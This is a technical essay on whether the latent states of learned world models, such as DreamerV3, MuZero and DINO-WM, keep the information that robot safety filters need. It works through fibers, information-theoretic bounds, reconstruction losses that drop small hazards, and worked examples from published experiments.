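# Whether learned latent states keep the information that safety predicates depend on

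## What it means for a latent state to determine a safety predicate

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. Robots use world models to compare possible actions before taking one, and some systems learn their whole behavior from simulated experience. Many world models have two parts. The encoder turns an observation, or a history of observations, into a vector of numbers called the latent state (or latent). The predictor computes how the latent changes under an action, so a planner can test many action sequences without moving the robot. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latent as "a learned statistic of history" and does not assume that it equals the physical state.

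*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a small simulated car that must not touch an obstacle as a benchmark. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The obstacle is a disc with a radius of 0.5 m. The physical state consists of three numbers, two for the car's position and one for its heading. The encoder takes the heading and a color image of 128 by 128 pixels (about 49,000 numbers) and produces a latent of 544 numbers. A safety predicate is a yes-or-no property of the physical state that a safety requirement refers to. Here the predicate is "the car is touching the obstacle", which is true whenever the car is within 0.5 m of the obstacle's center.

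Planners, safety filters (checks that pass a proposed action or replace it with a backup) and formal proofs often use only the latent state. If the encoder gives the same latent state to a car touching an obstacle and a car clear of it, any filter or proof that relies only on that state must treat the two cases alike, even if it is otherwise sound.

People accept this risk mainly because a proof about a few latent variables may be feasible when a proof about the full system is not. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that constructing the functions control engineers use to prove stability or safety is NP-hard in general, and the available computational tools become impractical as the number of state variables grows. But they also acknowledge that a guarantee about the latent system is not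 immediately useful, because the latent system is an artificial construct and the real system is what has to stay safe.

### Fibers

Write x for the physical state, g for the sensor and E for the encoder. A car in state x produces the observation o = g(x) and the latent z = E(g(x)). The fiber of z is the set of all physical states that end up at z:

F(z) = { x : E(g(x)) = z }

A latent z determines a safety predicate if no two reachable physical states share z and differ in the predicate. When this holds for every latent, some rule gives the predicate's correct value from z alone in every reachable state. Unreachable states don't matter, so an encoder may safely map a car that is touching something and a car hovering a meter above the floor to the same latent, because no car ever hovers like that.

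*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives a very small example. The state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁, so each fiber is a vertical line. If the system is safe when 1 − x₁ ≥ 0, safety is constant along every line and the latent determines it. If the system is instead safe when 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ ≥ 0, for some positive ℓ, a single line can contain both safe and unsafe states, so the latent no longer determines safety. The encoder discards the same information in both cases, so the amount discarded is a poor guide to whether the latent determines safety.

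*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the latent and the action can be correct for every state on a fiber where an action u is safe in some states and unsafe in others. Let r(z, u) be any rule that accepts or refuses u based on the latent z. If x and x′ have the same latent, r returns the same verdict for both. If u is safe in x and unsafe in x′, that verdict is wrong for at least one of them. A fiber containing two such states is "contaminated" for u.

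The proposition covers a lot, because r can be any function of the latent and the action. It can be a huge classifier, a value function learned over imagined futures, a barrier function from control theory or an alarm that goes off when the world model predicts badly. More labels and longer training can change which of the two states the rule gets wrong, and that is all they can do on such a fiber. (Randomness is no way out either: a rule that tosses a coin gives both states the same odds.)

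The exact definition is hard to apply to real data because a neural encoder rarely maps two different images to exactly the same numbers. Almost every latent in a log occurs only once, so no latent is shared by a safe and an unsafe case. But two latents that agree to five decimal places are still hard for any trained classifier to separate. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and count how often safe and unsafe cases fall in the same group.

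A filter can still avoid accepting any unsafe state if it also rejects some safe ones. Lutkus and colleagues define the latent safe set as the latents to which no unsafe state maps, so any physical state whose latent lies in this set is safe. But a safe state falls outside the set if even one unsafe state shares its latent. On a contaminated fiber, the designer must therefore choose between accepting unsafe states and rejecting safe ones.

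### Touching now and bound to touch

"The car is touching the obstacle" concerns the present. A filter that reacts only once this is true reacts too late, and so safe control mostly relies on a second predicate: the car is bound to touch the obstacle whatever it does from here on. Nakamura and colleagues write the first predicate with a margin ℓ(s) that is negative exactly when the car is inside the disc, and obtain the second from the recursion

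V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s under action a. V(s) is the worst margin that ever occurs if the car steers as well as it can. If V(s) is negative, contact is unavoidable.

Whether the car is touching the obstacle depends only on its position, but whether it is bound to touch the obstacle also depends on its heading. At 1 m/s and with a top turning rate of 1.25 radians per second, the car's tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m, so a car driving straight at the center of the obstacle can no longer get past once it is within about 1.02 m of the center. If two cars are at the same point 0.9 m from the center, one facing it and the other facing away, neither is touching the obstacle, but only the first is bound to. An encoder that keeps position and drops heading therefore determines "touching" perfectly but fails on "bound to touch". It gives both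 cars the same latent, so the predictor has to produce the same forecast (or distribution over forecasts) for both headings.

Conversely, a latent state can determine whether a car is bound to touch an obstacle without determining whether the two are already in contact. This could happen if an encoder maps a car touching the obstacle and a car one centimeter short of an unavoidable contact to the same latent state. So it makes little sense to ask whether a latent state is safe without naming the predicate.

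If the motion is deterministic, both predicates are properties of the current physical state, so the definition by fibers applies to both unchanged. If the motion is partly random, even the full state does not determine what will happen, so the predicate has to refer to the worst case or to a probability above some threshold.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call the corresponding failures estimation gaps and prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is currently violating a constraint. In a prediction gap, the observations show a violation once it has happened but are not enough to forecast it reliably, as with a spill from an opaque bottle that may or may not be full.

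Nakamura and colleagues run their recursion on latents, with a learned classifier in place of ℓ and the world model's predictor in place of f. They acknowledge that even a perfect solution would assure only that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

### How much of the label a latent carries

Whether a latent determines a predicate is a yes-or-no matter, and one bad fiber among millions is enough for a no. A graded measure is often more informative. Draw a physical state at random and let Y be its safety label, that is, the recorded value of the predicate, and Z its latent. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the latent. If a share p of the states is unsafe, it comes to −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the latent is known.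 Their difference is the mutual information:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The mutual information between the latent and the label is zero if the two are independent. It equals H(Y), the entropy of the label, exactly when the latent determines the label, except possibly on states with probability zero.

Suppose the car has 1,000 equally likely states, that 100 of them are unsafe, and that the encoder produces only two latents.

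| | Safe states | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 800 | 0 |
| Latent B | 100 | 100 |

The label's entropy is 0.469 bits. Latent A leaves no uncertainty about the label. On latent B, the label's two values are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. B accounts for a fifth of all states, so H(Y|Z) is 0.2 bits. The latent carries the remaining 0.269 bits, about 57% of the label's entropy.

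Measured by accuracy, however, the latent appears to add nothing. The best classifier that uses it answers "safe" on A, where it is right 800 times, and gives either answer on B, where it is right 100 times, for an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that ignores the latent and always answers "safe" also scores 90%.

A filter can still use this latent. A rule that must never accept an unsafe state can accept every state on A but must refuse every state on B, including 100 of the 900 safe states (11%). Without the latent, it would have to refuse all 900. In the terms of Lutkus and colleagues, the latent safe set contains only A.

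Like high accuracy, a high share of the label's entropy can be misleading. If a different encoder maps 99 of the unsafe states in the same set of 1,000 to latent B, and the remaining one to latent A with all 900 safe states, the latent carries about 98% of the label's entropy and the best classifier is right 99.9% of the time. Yet both latents contain an unsafe state, so the latent safe set is empty, and a rule that accepts no unsafe state has to refuse every safe one. Mutual information is an average over states, weighted by how often they occur, so a single rare hazard hardly changes it, whereas the fiber criterion depends on the worst case. Which matters more depends on how bad the rare hazard is, and for collision avoidance it is natural to care about both.

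A latent with hundreds of dimensions cannot be tabulated, so researchers usually measure I(Y;Z) indirectly. They freeze the encoder and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the latent. The probe's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Good performance is therefore evidence that the latent carries the label, but poor performance could mean either that the information is missing or that the probe cannot extract it.

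### Sensor loss and encoder loss

In the example, 100 safe and 100 unsafe states map to latent B, which can happen in two ways. In sensor loss, the observation never contained the information. For example, a crate may block the camera's view of the obstacle, so that a safe state and an unsafe one produce identical images. In encoder loss, the images differ, but the encoder maps them to the same latent.

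The second half of the proposition by Mootz and colleagues distinguishes information lost by the sensor from information lost by the encoder. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder maps them to the same latent. Each fiber of the whole pipeline is therefore a union of smaller sets, each containing the states that produce the same observation. A second encoder that reads the same observation can separate these smaller sets from each other but cannot split any of them.

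The graded counterpart is the data processing inequality from information theory. Processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about something else. With O for the observation:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;O)

This inequality holds for every encoder, including the second, and for both latents taken together, since both come from the same observation. A second encoder can therefore recover at most the difference between the two sides. The rest, H(Y) − I(Y;O), is sensor loss, and only a different observation can reduce it.

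Suppose the crate hides the obstacle in 80 of latent B's 200 states, 40 safe and 40 unsafe, and the images of these 80 are identical. In the other 120, the image clearly shows whether the car is touching the obstacle. Of the 0.2 bits about the label that the latent was missing, 0.08 are sensor loss and 0.12 are encoder loss. A perfect second encoder could reduce the number of safe states that a strict filter has to reject from 100 to 40, or from 11% to a little over 4%. Accepting the last 40 would require another camera, a touch sensor or a view from another position.

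Memory can also supply information missing from the current image. If the obstacle was in view two seconds ago, a history of observations contains its position even though the current image does not. An encoder can keep that position only if it receives the history rather than just the latest frame, so the boundary between sensor loss and encoder loss depends on how much of the past the encoder receives. When the input is a history, the "state" in the definition of a fiber has to include the relevant past, which is how Mootz and colleagues handle such encoders. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure in which a robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind something else, and its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. If the robot had the obstacle in view earlier,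 this is encoder loss, and a better encoder could have prevented it.

The inequality also holds when the training data is richer. Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict infrared images as well, although it receives only color images, and they note that this cannot add information to the color images. Training this way can still change which information the encoder keeps from them.

When sensor loss leaves some cases undecidable, we need a rule for counting them. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, study robots whose sensors map many physical states to one reading, so one history of actions and readings can fit several physical trajectories. For tasks defined on the physical states, they count a history as accomplishing the task only if every trajectory that fits it does. This is the same cautious convention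 as the latent safe set, applied to histories instead of latents.

### What a latent may drop

A latent can be trustworthy without keeping everything about the state. In the car example, the obstacle is a round disc, so rotating the whole scene about the disc's center does not change the danger. The distance to the center and the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the center are therefore enough to determine whether the car is touching the obstacle. Together with the steering command, these two numbers also determine their own values one step later and, by repetition, at every later step, so they determine "bound to touch" as well. A latent with only these two numbers discards the car's compass direction from the obstacle, so each fiber is a full ring of infinitely many states around the disc, all equally safe.

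Sakcak and colleagues have a definition that captures the second of these properties. Let κ be a labeling that sorts states into classes, and let φ(s, λ) be the state that follows s under the input λ. The labeling is sufficient if

κ(s) = κ(t) implies κ(φ(s, λ)) = κ(φ(t, λ))

for all states s and t and all inputs λ. In words, the current class and the input fix the next class. The car's position on its own fails this test, because two cars at one spot with different headings are in different places a moment later. Distance and relative heading pass it. A latent that passes the test and also determines "touching" has all that a planner needs to work out contact under any sequence of steering commands.

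In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) prove that minimal internal systems exist for a given task in a very general setting, up to reasonable assumptions about which systems count as equivalent, and that they are unique under some general conditions. Reducing such a system any further makes the task unsolvable. For some problems, the minimal system holds much less information than an estimate of the full physical state. It can even hold less than the predicate seems to require, because a robot that follows one fixed policy only has to distinguish situations that call for different actions. A planner that compares many possible actions needs more information, and so does a filter that must judge any action a planner proposes.

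These results concern which latents could exist, and they do not provide a method for training a neural encoder to produce the right two numbers. A latent that is minimal for one requirement can also be useless for another. If the car's room also contains a wall, distance and relative heading no longer determine whether the car is about to hit something, because locating the wall requires the number that the encoder dropped.

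The same mismatch arises when the encoder learns from a task rather than from the safety requirement. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the agent needs to choose between safe actions. If a car earns points for distance covered and loses none for scraping an obstacle, its encoder can map a scrape and a near miss to the same latent state, and the score can still be predicted without error.

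## Latents trained to reconstruct images

Reconstructing images is a stricter test of an encoder than predicting reward. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the camera image from the latent, and training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original. The best-known models of this type are the Dreamer agents. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that the third version, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings.

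### Encode, predict, decode

DreamerV3 trains on recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. Its latent has two parts, a memory h and a set of categorical variables z. At every time step t, the model goes through four steps.

1. It computes the memory hₜ from the previous memory, the previous z and the last action.
2. The predictor computes, from hₜ alone, a probability distribution p over the values that zₜ might take.
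3. The encoder reads the new image together with hₜ and computes its own distribution q, from which the model draws zₜ.
4. The decoder redraws the image from hₜ and zₜ, while two small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

When the model simulates a future, it has no new images, so it draws zₜ from p instead of q.

The training loss for one time step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

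L_pred covers the errors in the image, the reward and the continuation. For the image, it is half the squared difference between the redrawn and the original picture, summed over all pixel values. The other two terms are

L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p))

L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p)))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here measures how much the image added to what the memory already implied, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the quantity inside it as fixed, so L_dyn moves the predictor toward the encoder, and L_rep moves the encoder toward values that are easier to predict.

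L_rep adds 0.1 to the loss for each nat of information that the encoder takes from the image beyond the prediction, except the first nat, which the max exempts. Hafner and colleagues added this allowance, known as free bits, because training can otherwise settle on a latent that is trivial to predict but holds too little information about the image.

### Why reconstruction might keep hazards nobody listed

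Training with a pixel loss requires no reward, safety labels or list of dangers. If the decoder has to draw a glass at the edge of a table, the latent must contain information that lets it do so. *MuDreamer* (2024) proposes a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, but acknowledges that the pixel loss forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state.

If reconstruction is perfect, two states that produce different images cannot share a latent, because the decoder produces only one image from each latent. There is then no encoder loss, and the latent determines every predicate that the image determines. Only sensor loss remains. For example, if a pan looks the same hot or cold, its image doesn't show whether it is hot.

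Some evidence suggests that imperfect reconstruction also keeps a lot of information. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks after blocking either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. *Segment to Focus* (2026) finds that a related model, LAPO, reproduces deliberate distractions in robot videos with pixel accuracy, including a moving distractor video, camera shake and random color changes. The paper treats this as a fault because the distractions are unrelated to the robot's actions. For safety, the result is encouraging because LAPO kept these details without anyone specifying them. It may not extend to small hazards, though, since camera shake moves every pixel in the image and a hazard may occupy only nine.

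### What a small hazard costs and saves

A plain variational autoencoder is the simplest model for working out what information a latent keeps. It encodes and decodes single images, with no memory and no actions. Its loss is half the squared pixel error plus a KL term with a weight of 1. The squared-error term corresponds to a Gaussian decoder with unit variance. Averaged over images, the KL term is at least as large as the information the latent carries about them.

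Let a hazard cover 3 by 3 pixels in three color channels, 27 numbers in all, always at the same place and in 1% of frames. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the contrast c is the amount by which the hazard changes each number. Suppose the encoder either records the hazard's presence exactly or ignores it. Recording it costs at least the entropy of a 1% event:

−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.056 nats per frame

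If the encoder ignores the hazard, the decoder's best guess is the average, a ghost at 1% of the hazard's contrast in every frame. The expected squared error is then 0.01 × 0.99 × c² for each number. Recording the hazard removes this error and saves

½ × 27 × 0.0099 × c² ≈ 0.134 c²

| Hazard, present in 1% of frames | Cost (nats) | Saving (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels, contrast 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.005 | dropped |
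| 3 × 3 pixels, contrast 1 | 0.056 | 0.134 | kept |
| 10 × 10 pixels, contrast 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.059 | kept, narrowly |
| 3 × 3 pixels, contrast 1, anywhere in a 64 × 64 image | 0.139 | 0.135 | dropped, narrowly |

The hazard in the last row takes more information to encode because the latent must also record which of 3,844 positions it occupies. For the hazard with a fixed position, the break-even contrast is about 0.65.

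This calculation depends on an object's area, contrast and frequency, but not on how dangerous it is, so it gives the same result for a nail on the floor and a crumb of the same size and color. Even if the faint hazard appeared in half of all frames, recording it would save only 0.135 nats and require 0.693, so more examples would not make it worth recording. The bright hazard, at its fixed position, is worth recording unless it appears in fewer than about one frame in 270,000.

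If the encoder drops the hazard, states with and without it can share the same latent, so the latent no longer determines whether an action that the hazard makes unsafe is safe to take. The problem also occurs outside world models. *It's Not the Target, It's the Background* (2025), on finding small targets in infrared images, warns that squared error over a whole image can miss small but critical details.

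### How DreamerV3 changes the sum

DreamerV3 weights the encoder's KL penalty at a tenth of its full value. With that weight, encoding the faint 3-by-3 hazard adds 0.0056 to the penalty and reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.0053, so the two nearly cancel.

Because of the free nat, an encoder can keep a faint hazard in an empty room and lose the same hazard in a cluttered one. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that the one-nat floor in Dreamer applies after summing over all the categorical variables, so everything in the image shares a single free nat. If the rest of the scene is perfectly predictable, a frame in which the hazard appears carries ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of surprise, and the loss penalizes only 3.6 of them. Averaged over all frames, the penalty falls from 0.0056 to 0.0036, and keeping the hazard lowers the total loss. If other things in the scene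 already use up the free nat, the penalty stays at 0.0056, and keeping the hazard no longer lowers the loss.

Memory helps much more. DreamerV3 penalizes only information that its predictor did not expect, and a hazard that was there a moment ago is usually still there. If the faint hazard is still present in 1% of frames but stays for an average of 50 frames at a time, recording it adds about 0.003 nats per frame to the loss even at full weight, less than the 0.0053 it removes. This assumes that the predictor has learned that such objects persist, which may take many examples. The latent is most likely to omit hazards that appear briefly, such as a spark or a hand that darts into view.

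But free bits can hurt planning, because the same floor applies to L_dyn. Suppose the encoder always records whether a door is open, while the predictor always gives even odds. The divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If the rest of the scene is predictable, this is below the floor, so L_dyn doesn't train the predictor to do better. The current latent then correctly records whether the door is open, but simulated futures are wrong about it half the time.

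Hafner and colleagues write that complex 3D scenes call for a strong penalty on information, whereas games in which "individual pixels may matter" call for a weak one. They find that free bits with a small representation loss (L_rep) work for both. However, they judge this by task score, which can stay high even when the latent state omits a rare hazard.

### Safety filters that worked

In the first of three experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, a car must not touch a disc. The experiment is a fairly direct test of whether a reconstruction-trained latent can support a safety filter. They trained a Dreamer-type recurrent world model on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering, using image reconstruction as the objective. Alongside it, they trained a contact classifier on labels from the simulator and used it to supply the margin for the "bound to touch" value function.

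For comparison, a "privileged" filter was trained by the same method on the car's true position and heading, and both filters were scored against correct answers computed on a grid. The latent filter had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.984, and the privileged filter had 0.987. The latent filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe, compared with 1.1% for the privileged filter, but it wrongly classified 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 0.8%. Of 250 starting states from which a perfect driver could avoid the disc, the latent filter avoided contact in 240 and the privileged filter in 246.

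In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so no simple distance rule could express the requirement. The world model, DreamerV3, took images from two cameras and readings from the arm's joints as input. Over 50 trials, Nakamura and colleagues compared the unfiltered Dreamer policy with their filter and with SQRL, an existing method that estimates the risk of a violation and blocks actions above a threshold.

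| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, the value function flagged step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the last frame, step 28, when they had fallen. So the latent contained enough information about the blocks' tilt to predict the fall, although a failure rate of 20% is still high.

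Both tasks favor reconstruction. The disc never moves, so the decoder can learn its appearance, and the latent only needs to encode the car's position, which changes constantly and visibly. The red blocks are solid objects in plain view. Reconstruction also wasn't the only influence on the second latent. The Dreamer policy's reward included a penalty for toppled blocks, and DreamerV3 also trains its latent to predict reward. If the classifier's training signal reached the encoder, safety labels helped shape both latents.

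In the third experiment, a real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Its world model, DINO-WM, takes its latents from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and learns to predict the next latent without reconstructing images. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill, and labeled the failures by hand.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a policy that had learned to grasp the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed. Without the filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors and on a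 black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the predictor caused these failures rather than the encoder, because DINOv2 gives the bags similar latents but the model had never learned how the stiffer ones move.

### Small objects that go missing

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) argued in *Diffusion for World Modeling* that compressing images into discrete latents could lose small details such as a traffic light or a distant pedestrian. They compared IRIS, a world model that turns each image into discrete tokens, with their own model DIAMOND, which skips the compact latent and generates the next image directly by removing noise in a few steps. They trained both on the same 100,000 frames of expert play per game. In *Asterix*, IRIS showed an enemy as a reward in one frame, as an enemy in the next and as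 a reward again in the one after. The error covers only a few pixels, but it changes whether the player should approach the object or avoid it.

DIAMOND showed none of these inconsistencies, and agents trained inside it scored 3,699 in *Asterix*, against 854 for IRIS. But they scored only 288 in *Demon Attack*, against 2,034 for IRIS. The two systems also differ in many ways besides their use of tokens, so the frames are better evidence of lost detail than the scores.

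A world model can lose objects that matter to the task even if it doesn't use a compact latent. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the world models of five trained agents and let an independent player act on the frames they generated. The ball vanished from DreamerV3's frames, and the player's own paddle vanished from those of DIAMOND, which has no compact latent. They also trained new policies from scratch inside each frozen model and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The original DreamerV3 agent scored −5.5, and the new policy scored −20.9. For STORM, which also predicts latents, the score fell from 18.7 to −21.

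When the ball vanishes from the decoded images, the encoder may have lost it, the predictor may have lost it later, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. The result does show that an agent's score is a poor test of its world model. Lu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training hides the errors because the agent keeps collecting new data that corrects the model, and their tests partly support this. A safety filter like that of Nakamura and colleagues learns inside a frozen model, so new data doesn't correct the model's errors.

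### Object weights and what they cost

If the pixel loss gives too little weight to the hazard, an obvious remedy is to weight the hazard's pixels more heavily. In the example above, with a weight of 11 on those pixels, encoding the hazard would reduce the reconstruction loss by about 0.059 nats, up from 0.0053 and just above the full penalty for encoding it.

Lu and colleagues used SAM2, a segmentation model, to locate the Pong ball in every recorded frame, and added the average squared error inside the ball's outline to the loss. Because this is an average, the ball's small size does not shrink the new term. They trained each world model three times on the same recorded play, with different weights on the new term, and then trained a policy on the images it generated. The policies' mean scores in the real game were as follows.

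| World model | No extra term | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −21.0 | −13.4 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | −18.7 | −20.8 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −21.0 | −16.1 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | −8.0 | −20.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four of the five models improved at some weight, so the ball had been getting too little of the training signal. The fifth, STORM, did not improve because its main fault was a poor response to the player's actions. The best weight varies from model to model, and the wrong weight can give worse results than no weight. When Lu and colleagues repeated the test on play recorded by a different agent, DreamerV3's best weight moved from 0.1 to 0.01. They also chose each model's weight using the same scores they report, which probably makes the gains look larger than they are.

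The bigger drawback of object weights is that someone must name the objects. This weakens the best argument for reconstruction, which was that it might preserve hazards nobody had listed. The weights can also make the model reconstruct everything else poorly. When *Segment to Focus* restricted the loss to the robot's outline, the model drew the robot sharply but reduced everything outside the outline to a blurred texture. A milder weight would do less harm, but it would still shift training away from the rest of the image.

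Other methods choose the important pixels without needing a person to name objects. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers patches of the image, measures how much the controller's action changes, and gives the influential pixels more weight. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that models based on reconstruction get substantially worse when the relevant objects are small or the scene is cluttered, and it filters the image for task relevance before encoding. Both methods take relevance from the controller or the task. When relevance comes from the controller, a hazard that the controller wrongly ignores gets a low weight.

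*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each object its own representation, using a few annotated examples. Its segmentation can fail when a scene contains several identical objects, and its object representations are poorly suited to walls and boundaries. The method therefore also takes the raw image as input, which is essential for a robot that must not hit walls.

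Larger latents can hold more detail, so the encoder doesn't have to choose what to keep, but the faint hazard was lost because of the KL penalty for encoding it, not a lack of capacity. A latent with 64 categorical variables of 32 values each can hold up to 222 nats, thousands of times what the hazard needs. *DreamFormer* (2026) uses a latent of this size for robot manipulation and finds it more prone to collapse, a failure in which the latent stops carrying information. The KL penalty is summed across twice as many variables as in the smaller latent, so the same loss weights penalize the encoder more, and the model needs an extra loss term that rewards varied latents. Alonso and colleagues also point out that increasing the number of discrete latents takes more computation.

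Lowering the weight on L_rep works more directly. At half of DreamerV3's weight, recording the faint hazard adds 0.0028 to the weighted L_rep term, even in a cluttered scene, and reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.0053, so the encoder should keep it. The encoder should then also keep every crumb and reflection of the same size, contrast and frequency, and the predictor has to forecast all of them.

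## Latents trained to predict reward and value

A latent trained to predict reward and value can leave out most of the visual details, such as crumbs and reflections, that image reconstruction tends to keep. The model has no decoder, and its latent only has to support predictions of how well the agent will do. The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play board games and Atari video games without being given their rules.

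### MuZero's three targets

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which has three networks. The encoder turns past observations into a latent. The predictor takes a latent and an action, and outputs the next latent and the reward for that step. The third network takes a latent and outputs the policy, which gives a probability for each action, and the value, which is the expected sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less.

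To choose a move, MuZero searches through possible action sequences in latent space. The search also supplies training targets. Training takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes its first moment, and runs the predictor for five steps along the actions the agent really took. It then makes three comparisons along the way:

1. The predicted reward is compared with the reward the agent received.
2. The predicted value is compared with the final result in a board game. In Atari, the target is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows.
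3. The predicted policy is compared with the share of the search that went to each action.

The loss adds up the three errors over all steps k, plus a small term that keeps the network weights θ from growing:

L = Σₖ (L_reward + L_value + L_policy) + c‖θ‖²

MuZero's loss does not compare the latent with an image or a physical state. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the latent need not match the true state or hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules of each game, in Go, chess and shogi. Its median human-normalized score over 57 Atari games was about 20 times human level.

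### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of when such a model is good enough. Planners compute values by repeating a step called the Bellman update. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here a is the action that π picks in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Repeating the update from any starting v leads to the true value of π. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, so it has its own update, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

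T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

Such a model may be wrong about where the robot will be next, as long as every function in 𝒱 has the right expected value under its prediction.

Many different models can satisfy the condition. For a robot on a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves, a full table of transition probabilities has 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 free numbers. Matching one function v under every policy imposes one equation for each cell and move, 400 in all. A model that is exact for planning with ten such functions can therefore still have about 35,600 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as Π and 𝒱 grow, until only the true model remains.

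They regard this freedom as an advantage because real models have limited capacity. When a family of models is too small to contain the true one, training for accurate next-state predictions can select a model that gives wrong values, even though another model in the family gives the right ones. The selected model uses its capacity on transitions that don't affect the plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still presents MuZero as a model of the quantities that matter for planning.

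The principle also applies to MuZero's own loss. A long-run form of the condition requires the model to give each policy in Π its true value. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes a result from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in this long-run condition. If training drove the simplified loss to zero, the model would give every policy in Π its true value.

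### Two corridors

A robot at a fork can reach its charging station through either of two corridors, each ten steps long. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 at every other step. A person stands at the eighth step of the right-hand corridor, which is so narrow that the robot brushes against them as it passes. The person is clearly visible to the camera, so there is no sensor loss.

Suppose the encoder maps each step in the right-hand corridor to the same latent as the matching step on the left. The reward and value predictions are still exact, because the rewards are the same and the value depends only on the number of steps left. The search starts from the same latent in both corridors, so it returns the same action. The next latent is also correct, so the merged latent passes the sufficiency test of Sakcak and colleagues. Merging the corridors does not increase any of MuZero's three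 losses.

But the latent for step eight now covers both a robot touching a person and a robot touching nothing, so it doesn't determine the collision predicate. At step seven, going forward is safe on the left and unsafe on the right, so the fiber there is contaminated, and no filter working on the latent can classify the move correctly in both cases. At the fork, the predictor gives the same forecast for turning left and right, so a planner has no basis for choosing the empty corridor.

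The loss permits this merger without requiring it. MuZero has no counterpart to Dreamer's KL penalty, so keeping a trace of the person costs almost nothing, and a large encoder may well keep one by accident. Nothing in training protects the trace, though. Grimm and colleagues even point out that, among value-equivalent models, a designer can choose a much simpler one "without compromises". For reward that is true. (Bisimulation, the subject of the next section, makes a related kind of merging an explicit aim.)

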